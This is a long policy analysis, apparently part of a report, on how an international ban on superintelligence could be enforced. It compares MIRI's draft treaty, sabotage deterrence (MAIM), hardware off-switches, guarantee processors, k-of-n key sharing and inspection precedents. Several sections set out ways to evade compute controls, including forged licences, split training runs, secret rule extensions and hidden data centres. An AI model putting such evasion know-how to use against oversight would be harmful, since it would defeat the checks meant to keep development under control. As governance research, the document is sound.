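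Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states will act against what they see as a mortal threat whatever a treaty says, and that written rules at least make it possible to limit those actions. This is reasonable, because diplomats could cite the agreed text against an attacker, and a government that values its reputation may take it seriously. The rules are likely to matter least to a government so strong that a bad reputation would do it little harm.

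A smaller country that felt bullied could leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain open to Protective Actions afterwards. A country that never joined would do little better. In a post about such countries, MIRI proposes denying them chips and banning imports of their AI services, partly because cheap foreign services could undercut members' companies. This is reasonable, because otherwise countries would profit from skipping the safety rules, but the import ban would also suit a member that only wanted to protect its own industry.

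The exit terms constrain powerful states less. A departing state's chips must go somewhere the Council approves, but a departing Council member can vote on where its own chips go and could use its army to resist the decision. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, and note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

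### A secret exemption

If the United States hid a forbidden training run, another member could ask for a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft. Once the Council agreed, the United States would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. But the United States could vote against an inspection of itself. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the accused state can't take part in the vote. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state could also delay an inspection by rejecting inspectors, because it and the accuser must both approve the team.

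China would have better options than other members. China and the United States promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, and not to hide forbidden work from them. If China found the run this way, the United States could block the Council from confirming it but could not veto a Chinese Protective Action. Scher and colleagues regard this kind of deterrence as central to the agreement. The strongest check on a Council member is therefore the other member's ability to wreck its data centres. That check fails if one of them becomes dominant, because the weaker one would no longer have the means to act, even though it would still have the legal right.

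The draft does less to stop the two powers from exempting themselves together. The technical body can grant special licences for any run above the limit that the Director-General considers safe, unless a Council member objects. The Council appoints and can dismiss the Director-General. The article on training doesn't require anyone to tell the other members about these licences, and details of the technical body's tests on new models stay secret by default. The two powers could therefore comply with the draft while running a large joint project that no one else knew about.

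Supporters of a ban might answer that no sane leader would want the exemption. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this case. It compares building superintelligence to suicide and predicts that leaders who understand this will keep the treaty sincerely. It concedes that a reckless government might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that the real odds are nothing like this.

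But an enforcer might come to believe that its own project carries roughly those odds, and in Aarne and Petrie's model a 5% risk doesn't deter a state that is certain to win. So the argument protects best against governments that share MIRI's view of the danger, and only while they share it.

### Use against citizens

Article IX would require every member to have an agency that tracks researchers working near forbidden topics and punishes those who do forbidden research. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in organisations that seem risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and chip companies, which governments might also monitor, employ roughly a million.

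Most of the protections are against foreign officials. A researcher's own government can supervise an interview to prevent misconduct, and reports to the Council must keep private matters confidential where possible. The researcher has very little protection against their own government. The article doesn't limit what the agency may do with the information it collects or require a judge's approval. Only member states can bring a dispute, so a journalist whose messages ended up in the agency's files could not bring a complaint under the agreement.

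Scher and colleagues also suggest adopting a rule from intelligence agencies: an agency can't pass on information from a foreign partner without the partner's permission, possibly not even to oversight bodies. This would reduce leaks, but it could also prevent a parliamentary committee from finding out what the agency was doing.

Their main reply to the charge of authoritarianism is that the present course concentrates power more than a ban would. If nobody stops the race, they expect a private company, perhaps with government partners, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the builders managed to control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power and could make their rule permanent. A ban would give the world time to set up better institutions first.

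Scher and colleagues add that governments already have many of the powers a ban needs. The United States, for example, conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where a ban requires new powers, they think multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency would make misuse less likely.

The comparison is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Tracking several thousand researchers is surely a smaller threat to liberty than permanent rule by ten people. But it compares a ban with no ban, so it can't show that this draft protects citizens as well as a ban could. The draft also adopts the safeguards on Scher and colleagues' list unevenly. Two governments share control, and the research restrictions allow narrow AI for uses such as medical diagnosis. But the draft leaves safeguards on the new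 domestic powers to national lawmakers, and the United States and China would presumably write very different laws.

### A wider council

The book's website has another version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It keeps most of the same articles but gives more countries a say, through a larger council and a conference where each member state has one vote.

| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
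|---|---|---|
| Council members | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Both members | A majority |
| Finding that a state broke the rules | Both members | A majority |
| Approving a monitored training run | An American and a Chinese inspector | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
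| Allowing exceptions to the training limit | The technical body, unless either member objects | Two thirds of the council |
| Who sees information about declared training runs | The technical body and both governments | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Amending the agreement | Both members | Every member state, or a council recommendation that none rejects within 90 days |

In the wider version, the United States couldn't stop eight of the fifteen council members from having it inspected or from condemning its strike. The council would also have to report each Protective Action to the full conference. Smaller states would be much better off than under the US–China draft.

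China could lose votes in this council and might refuse to join if it fears a hostile majority. A dominant state could also press weaker members to vote its way. Even an honest majority would need someone able to punish that state.

### Letting any strong state stop a project

Another approach does without a central enforcer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to build an AI strong enough to dominate its rivals, or one that might escape control, can expect those rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

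The rival would escalate its sabotage in steps. Spies would first find out what the project is doing. Hackers or insiders would then quietly corrupt the training or make chips fail more often. If this didn't work, the rival would openly attack the cooling system or the power supply. The most extreme step would be to bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this standoff, and say they are analysing it, not calling for attacks. They don't expect a voluntary halt to last, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid. They also don't want the standoff to go on for decades, but hope it will delay superintelligence until states can develop it slowly under joint supervision.

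MAIM deals with a secret exemption better than MIRI's Council does, because a rival that finds a hidden training run can act at once, without a vote. Several states would hold this power, so none could exempt itself as long as the others could still find and reach its data centres.

The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues offers less protection against the other abuses. They write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. They include no standard of evidence and no review, so a government could cripple a competitor's harmless project and claim to have feared it. The proposal doesn't protect citizens, because a government could still use its permitted AI systems against its own critics. AI researchers might even lose privacy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states collect information on researchers' professional activities, and note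 that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

### Accidents, false accusations and a growing lead

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who doesn't. A president who doubts that rivals would really attack may continue a project, and then see the attack as the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this danger by having states spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build large data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from reckless regimes.

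These measures would help, but clear signals are hard to combine with secret sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, which makes sabotage easier to hide. For the same reason, a government could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. But *Against racing to AGI* grants that an unrestrained race also makes escalation more likely, so MAIM could still be safer than such a race.

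Hendrycks and colleagues rely on inspection to limit false accusations. A state that can threaten sabotage can demand to look inside a rival's data centres, which gives the rival a way to show that its project is innocent, if it is. They also imagine an AI system that examines the code on site and reports only whether the project is dangerous, so the inspecting state learns no secrets. They call this idea speculative. Such a system would help when a government sincerely fears a rival's project, but a government that wanted an excuse for sabotage could reject the result or refuse to trust the system.

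A growing technological lead is the most serious problem, because MAIM depends on each side being able to hurt the other. A dominant state might find and sabotage every foreign project while protecting its own. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it could protect them. They argue that no one can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground takes three to five times as long and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still compromise it. This suggests that a country could fall well behind in AI and still stop the leader.

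Cheap hacking might also help the weaker side. If a break-in costs a few hundred dollars, as in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, a state doesn't need to be rich to attempt one. But a leader with better AI would probably also have better defences.

However, the argument about missiles and bunkers applies to giant data centres. *Against racing to AGI* expects MAIM to be temporary because chips and training methods keep improving. A forbidden project that fits into an ordinary office building is hard to find, let alone bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and capacity for sabotage, but adds that states can deliberately increase both.

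States could check one another by agreeing to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation. A similar treaty could forbid fortified data centres. But the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. As a state's lead grows, it has less reason to stay vulnerable.

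### Adding an organisation that states can shut down

Multi-sovereign deterrence, an extension of MAIM, would combine an international organisation with separate powers for its member states. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips into a few guarded sites, develop AI there and supply it to members. This is less strict than MIRI's ban because development would continue wherever the organisation judged it safe. The proposal is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 placed the coal and steel industries of six countries, including France and West Germany, under a shared executive. Ministers could restrain this executive, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it.

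The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to ordinary computing. Harsher penalties would need larger majorities. The organisation could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences against its misuse.

A large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could order a pause in development or trigger off-switches in the chips. As a last resort, any state with the necessary weapons could attack the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason. If one government captured the organisation, the others would still have tools that that government didn't control.

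This design has two advantages over MIRI's Council. The body that builds AI isn't the only one that can stop it, and no single government can veto action against itself. A secret exemption would be difficult inside the guarded sites, where many states would be watching, but detecting one elsewhere would still depend on somebody finding the chips.

Citizens might lose much of their privacy, because the organisation would monitor every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world. If most people used those systems, the organisation would have a record of what they asked their doctors' software and what their newspapers were investigating. Members would need strict rules on who could read it.

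Under the 30% threshold, thirty governments in an organisation of 100 states could stop a dangerous project even if the great powers were protecting it. But a dominant state with thirty dependent allies could use the same rule to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks. Raising the threshold to 60% would make this abuse harder, but it would also let 41 states protect a forbidden project by refusing to act.

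## Can the power to switch off AI chips be shared so that no state can use it alone?

A dominant state could make its promises more believable by giving up sole control of the off-switches in AI chips. Several governments would each hold a key, and the chips would run only with enough of their signatures. How much this helps depends on how many signatures are required and what a signature permits, since a government can abuse the power to keep chips running as well as the power to stop them.

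### How a chip checks a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. It stops performing that operation unless it has recently received a valid licence.

The licence relies on public-key cryptography, which uses pairs of linked numbers. The holder of a private key can sign a message with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The check has four steps:

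1. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero operations. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends that number to the authoriser.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that random number and sends the licence back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the licence matches its random number.
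4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, so the chance that a block will ever repeat a number the authoriser has already signed is negligible. The chip stops when licences stop arriving, so nobody has to send it a command. This is useful because a stolen chip might be in a shielded building with no internet connection.

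A chip with only one block would give an attacker a single target. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. To run that chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them. Petrie mainly wants to stop a well-funded private group, perhaps one with a billion dollars. Stopping a state is a more ambitious goal, since a state may have helped design the chip or know a secret weakness in the cryptography. A dominant enforcer might well have both advantages.

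Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be. Each licence is tied to one block's random number, so the authoriser can renew one owner's chips and refuse another's. A government that held the only private key could shut down a rival's ports and leave its own running. A thief who copied the key could license any number of chips, and if someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests storing backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to sign.

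### How a guarantee processor enforces rules

A plain off-switch can't distinguish a hospital's analysis of scans from a forbidden training run. A guarantee processor is meant to tell them apart, at least under rules that engineers can write as a program. Petrie and Aarne (2025) would ideally put it where data enters and leaves the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). It can block work that breaks the rules and issue a signed certificate for work that complies, which the owner can show to inspectors without revealing the model.

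For example, a rule might prohibit training runs above a certain number of operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the count goes with it, and the receiving processor adds it to a list with a separate entry for each chip that contributed. The separate entries avoid counting the same work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total could reach 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Once the sum of the entries passes the limit, the processors halt the work.

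A developer might try to split a large run into several smaller ones, feeding the result of each into the next as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processors could either require an auditor to vouch for incoming data or delay the data for months. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

The rules would have to change as AI develops, so the processor must be able to accept updates. It would install an update only with enough valid signatures from a list of authorised signers, counting each signer once. To stop owners from ignoring updates they dislike, Petrie and Aarne would also require the chip to have a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest version of the rules it may use.

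### Five key holders

This is k-of-n approval, a rule under which an action needs the signatures of at least k out of n key holders. Suppose there are five holders: the United States, China, the European Union, India and a group of smaller states that votes together. If k is 3, any three of them can approve an action. Blocking it also takes three, because two refusals still leave three signatures. In general, it takes n − k + 1 holders to block an action. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, but one refusal can't block an action that needs four signatures out of five.)

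| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block | If the action is adopting a new rule | If the action is renewing everyone's licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Any holder can impose it alone | Chips stop only if all five refuse |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | Any two can impose it | Any four can stop all chips |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any three can impose it | Any three can stop all chips |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | Four can overrule the fifth | Any two can stop all chips |
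| 5 of 5 | 1 | Every holder has a veto | Any one can stop all chips |

The power to block a licence renewal is much more dangerous than the power to block a new rule, which is fairly mild because the old rules stay in place. If renewals need four of the five signatures, India and the European Union could together refuse to renew anyone's licences until the other three gave them better trade terms. If renewals need all five, either could do this alone.

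Suppose the holders license each data centre separately. If any one signature keeps chips running, the United States can't switch off the data centres that China's ports rely on, because China can sign for them itself. But either country can also sign for a hidden data centre that is training forbidden AI, so this rule protects well against coercion but does nothing to prevent secret exemptions. If all five holders must sign, a secret exemption becomes much harder, because any of them can refuse to license a data centre it hasn't inspected. But the United States could then coerce China by refusing to license the data centres that Chinese hospitals rely on.

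For a plain off-switch, changing k can't reduce both dangers at once. Licensing a forbidden project takes at least k colluding holders, and shutting down a lawful one takes n − k + 1 refusals. These numbers always add up to n + 1, or six with five holders, so raising one lowers the other. Adding holders would help, since with nine holders and k at 5, either abuse would take five of them. But this works only if the holders are independent. If the United States can count on two of the others, a three-of-five rule gives it sole control in practice.

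Guarantee processors ease this conflict, because a licence for one permits only work that follows the rules. One signature could be enough to keep a chip running, while changing the rules would require all five. China could then keep the chips its ports depend on running during a dispute, but couldn't authorise a forbidden training run on them.

The holders would also have to protect the list of signers. Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who can sign and how many signatures each decision needs. If three signatures were enough for such an update, three holders could remove the other two and then do as they liked.

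### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Aarne and Petrie combine several of these ideas. In their basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs must all sign any new rules, and each version of the rules expires after about three months. If the signatories can't all agree on a replacement, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

**Unanimous approval** prevents a group of states from writing rules against another. Without it, a majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country, or force the leading AI developer to share its technology. But the rules can then be only as strict as the least worried signatory will accept, and agreement takes longer as the number of signatories grows. This is a problem for an AI ban because its computing limit would have to fall as training methods improved. A government that had lost interest in the ban could make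 it less effective by refusing to sign each new limit.

**Expiry dates on the rules** force everyone to adopt the latest version. Without them, a state could delay its own update until the others had tightened theirs. But every chip locks if negotiations fail, so any signatory could demand concessions as the deadline approached. Aarne and Petrie see a particular danger if that signatory has already found a way round the controls on its own chips, because the lockdown would then hurt only its rivals.

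Extensions remove most of this threat by letting some of the signatories keep the old rules in force, but they also let a government cheat. It could publicly sign stricter rules, then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority for an extension makes this harder, but with only three signatories, two could refuse together and demand concessions from the third. Chips could also report which version they were running, but a government might claim to have lost some.

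As another remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

**A guaranteed minimum of permitted computing** would take effect if the rules expired. Small clusters could run anything, and larger ones might be allowed to run previously approved programs. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. A hospital could keep using its approved software while governments argued, so a refusal to sign would be a weaker threat. States might then accept a system in which others could outvote them.

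However, this guaranteed minimum would be hard to build into early versions. Its level is also difficult to choose, because a generous one would leave room for forbidden work as training became more efficient, and a very low one would protect hardly anyone. Petrie and Aarne warn that if someone discovered a security flaw in the minimum, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

**Rules that can only loosen** give owners the firmest protection against a future government. They are also among the easier safeguards to build, because designers can make updates optional. Owners will then install only the updates that give them more freedom. But nobody can tighten the rules when new dangers appear or force an owner to fix a security flaw, so they are a poor match for a ban whose limit must fall over time. Aarne and Petrie imagine that such rules might work after a major AI disaster.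 New chips could start with almost all large computations prohibited, and governments could add exceptions as they learned what was safe.

Governments might also try to write permanent limits on future rules, such as a ban on any rule that puts one country at a disadvantage. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can state such a ban precisely enough for a chip to check. Almost any rule about AI will affect some countries more than others.

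### When one state escapes the rules

In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, one state discovers a flaw that lets it quickly remove the limits on a large number of chips. The other states would want to fix the flaw, or to lift the limits on their own chips to keep up. Under unanimous approval, either change needs the signature of the state that found the flaw, which can refuse. If it did, it would be the only state able to train advanced AI, because the other states' chips would still be limited. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility could keep important states from joining.

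A dominant enforcer is more likely than most states to find such a flaw, since it would probably have the best hackers and might be home to the company that designed the chips. If it found one, the veto meant to protect weaker states would instead protect the enforcer from them.

If four signatures out of five were enough, the other holders could pass the repair without the state that had escaped. But any four could also pass a rule aimed at an innocent fifth state. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different changes, so four holders could be enough for a security repair, while a new restriction would need all five. Somebody would still have to decide which updates count as repairs, and a long update can both fix a flaw and add a restriction.

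For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported their activity and didn't block anything. Once the other states discovered cheating, they could drop their own limits immediately. Such chips also would not give governments any new power to switch chips off. But reporting works only if other states can punish the violations it reveals, and they may be unable to punish a dominant state.

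### No secret surveillance and no secret shutdown

In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, the computer scientist David Dalrymple set out what chip owners should be able to demand (Dalrymple, 2025). The title is short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", the general name for systems built around guarantee processors.

Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that no authority can use the hardware to spy on them, whatever updates it receives later. The controls should therefore work even if data can physically flow into the data centre but not out. For example, a chip could check its location from signed satellite signals without sending anything back. Petrie's off-switch doesn't meet this standard because it has to send out its random numbers, about 10 kilobytes in all. Petrie accepts that this may worry operators who keep their data centres cut off from the internet.

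The governing authority should be able to block certain computations even if the owner has secret help from a foreign government, but only under policies it has disclosed, with no hidden way to shut down somebody's work. Dalrymple also wants a quorum of key holders to be able to change its own membership, so that one country could start the system and share control later. The quorum could permanently rule out some future policies as well.

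These requirements would stop the enforcer from using the chips to read a rival's data or a newspaper's files, and from passing off a deliberate shutdown as a technical fault. They wouldn't stop it from cutting off a rival under an announced policy, unless the quorum had already ruled that out or enough key holders refused to sign.

An exemption would be harder to hide in a published policy, but Dalrymple allows policies to contain some confidential data, such as the questions in a security test. Key holders would need to check that the confidential part contained nothing else. He also suggests that policies could change as often as every ten minutes to respond to an emergency, which would leave very little time for such checks.

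### All chips or none

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a blunter system in his post *d/acc* (5 January 2025). Large-scale AI hardware, though not consumer devices, would need signatures every week from all three of a group of major international bodies to keep running. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device in the world, so there would be no practical way to authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

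Buterin intends the three bodies to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. He expects any ordinary safety law to exempt the government's own armed forces, and thinks an exemption would be much harder to arrange if the limit were built into the hardware. He also criticises export controls for assuming that one's own side can be trusted, and would prefer to limit everyone equally.

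This protects well against selective coercion. The United States couldn't use the signatures to switch off China's ports without stopping its own, and no government could use them to silence one newspaper. During a pause, a military data centre that uses the controlled hardware would stop along with everyone else's.

But in an ordinary week, chips in a secret training run would receive the same signatures as chips in a hospital, so the scheme can't enforce a permanent ban that leaves other AI running. The three bodies also can't refuse to license stolen chips, whereas the ability to do so is one of the main attractions of Petrie's individual licences. The chips would need another way to reject old signatures, such as a trusted clock, because a signature that works on every device can't be tied to a random number generated by each chip.

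Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body stop the world's AI. A dominant state that controlled one of the bodies could threaten to do this, especially if it had a large stock of older chips that don't need the signatures. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

### How close is the hardware?

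Governments can't yet buy any of these mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling or monitoring AI hardware. It judges that off-switches and guarantee processors still need research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, though Petrie and Aarne mention a limited prototype that measures a chip's power use. Shared cryptographic control over training runs gets the paper's lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one doesn't respond.

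Developing the controls would take between 18 months and four years, according to estimates that Ansari collected, and deploying them widely would take another four. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI work, counting from when a manufacturer starts. A ban that began sooner would have to rely on inspectors and chip registers for most of the world's hardware. Ansari also warns that governments may lose the chance to introduce such controls, because they are practical only while a few companies make all the advanced chips.

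Tracking a chip's location is much closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Ansari thinks software could soon do this on chips like the H100.

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch chips being smuggled to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which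 relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it.

The Act was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the Act would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks. In the same week, Nvidia said it would make some foreign cloud companies adopt software that can track processors for US government audits.

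Neither measure creates an off-switch, but a location check could become part of one if chips also needed licences, since whoever issued the licences could refuse one to any chip that wasn't where its owner had registered it. Under American law alone, the US government would decide which chips to license, and no other country would hold a key.

### Who would trust the chips?

China has already alleged that an American chip contains hidden controls. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by US experts that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia's chief security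 officer wrote in August that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that adding them would help hackers.

China may also have had commercial reasons for the accusation, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But an openly installed off-switch would be even harder to trust, because China would have to believe that all five key holders controlled the switch and that the American designer hadn't kept a secret sixth key. Ansari regards the politics of remote shutdown as a bigger obstacle than the engineering, because many states won't accept a system that gives another country such leverage.

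Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the system together and justify every choice to each other. Each bloc could also supply a guarantee processor, with the chip running only if both processors agreed. Each side could then trust the processor it supplied. However, a hidden fault in either processor could stop the chip, just as either holder can block a decision that both must sign. Aarne and Petrie also mention using three processors and following the majority.

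Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie would combine this with cameras, independent testing and random allocation of chips to buyers. A saboteur would then have to get past several separate checks and still couldn't predict who would receive the compromised chips.

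### Could an AI leader forge the signatures?

If a state learned to forge signatures, the choice of k would no longer matter, because the state could produce all five itself. It could secretly exempt itself by licensing hidden data centres or writing itself looser rules. Switching off a rival's chips would be harder, because they switch off when licences stop arriving, and a forger can't prevent the real key holders from sending them. A forged update could disable the chips instead, but the rival would have to install it.

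The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, made this danger less theoretical. While testing unreleased AI models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, and they have not named the algorithms or released their methods. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses didn't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist quantum computers that could break much of today's public-key cryptography. Both companies have moved their own switch to these standards forward to the first half of 2027.

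Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an older and very common signature method. The statement doesn't make clear whether ECDSA is affected, so it is no evidence that anyone can forge a chip licence today. But it does show that the companies with the best AI can discover such weaknesses before others do, and that their government may hear of them first. In this case the companies also told the public, but an enforcer that made a similar discovery in a secret project would have a strong reason not to.

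Chips are also hard to repair. Ansari notes that owners may have to replace the hardware if a cryptographic method built into it fails. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of security block in each chip, using different methods, including some designed to resist quantum computers. A forger who had broken only one method would still be unable to make many of the blocks work. Some blocks could use no cryptography and instead require parts of a long secret number that the manufacturer had shared with the authoriser. Dalrymple likewise wants chips to include post-quantum methods from the start, since owners may need them before the hardware wears out.

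Mixing methods seems a sensible defence, but nobody can be sure how long it would last. Researchers are still reviewing the newer algorithms, and a dominant AI developer could try to break all of them at once. Key holders would at least need a plan for replacing the chips quickly and a way to detect data centres running without a licence from them.

### What chip control can't reach

Even a perfect shared off-switch would restrain only the enforcer's powers that depend on AI chips. A security agency can read researchers' messages with ordinary computers and access to the phone network. Aarne and Petrie would keep these controls out of personal devices, which is good for privacy but means the key holders couldn't stop a government from tapping a phone.

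A guarantee processor can also do little to restrict hacking tools. Aarne and Petrie point out that searching a computer system for weaknesses is the same computation whether the searcher wants to repair the system or attack it, so the processor can't block one and allow the other. An attack also doesn't necessarily take much computing, as the cheap break-ins in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise suggest.

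If the other key holders refused to help switch off a foreign data centre, the enforcer could still bomb it or cut its power. At home, the enforcer's police could seize a newspaper's servers whether or not their licences were valid. Shared keys would make coercion riskier, because other states can see a missile strike and may respond to it, while a missing licence might look like a technical fault. This risk will do less to deter an enforcer that has little fear of retaliation.

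## Could other states inspect the enforcer and find a secret exemption?

Sharing the keys to AI chips would not stop the enforcer from filling a hidden data centre with older chips that need no licence. Other states would learn of the site only by looking for it, so they would want a right to inspect the enforcer, as it inspects them.

A right to inspect is worth little unless each side can respond to a refusal by withholding something the other wants. The simplest response is to deny access to one's own sites. But an enforcer that could already see into other states' data centres, by satellite or by hacking, would lose little if those states refused its inspectors.

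### Inspection between equals

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, ten times at bases with deployed weapons and eight times at places such as storage sites. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. By early 2023 the two countries had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

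Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from travelling. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, but promised to respect its numerical limits. The United States then stopped sending its own data and most notifications, and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas.

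When Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, the United States was able to close its own in return. This kept Russia from inspecting without being inspected, but it didn't restart inspections, because the underlying dispute was about Ukraine. An AI agreement could also break down over a dispute unrelated to AI.

American satellites could still watch Russian missile silos, but they couldn't count the warheads inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US government assessment that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. That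 left the two countries with no binding limits on these weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that without shared information each side will plan for the worst.

A few extra warheads matter little to a country that has more than a thousand, but the same degree of doubt about a hidden AI project could be intolerable, because a single successful project might give its owner a decisive lead.

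Argentina and Brazil have had more lasting success. Both secretly enriched uranium under military rule, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. In 1991 they founded a joint nuclear inspectorate, ABACC, which still operates. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks both. If either country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend it or leave.

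ABACC is good evidence that rivals can inspect each other for decades without an outside power forcing them to. But Argentina and Brazil had already stopped being serious enemies. Both had returned to elected government by 1985, and their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants before the agency existed. They were also fairly equal, and neither had a bomb to give up. Even so, in 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to protect what it called commercial technology, and the IAEA had to settle for a partial view.

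### When only one side can refuse

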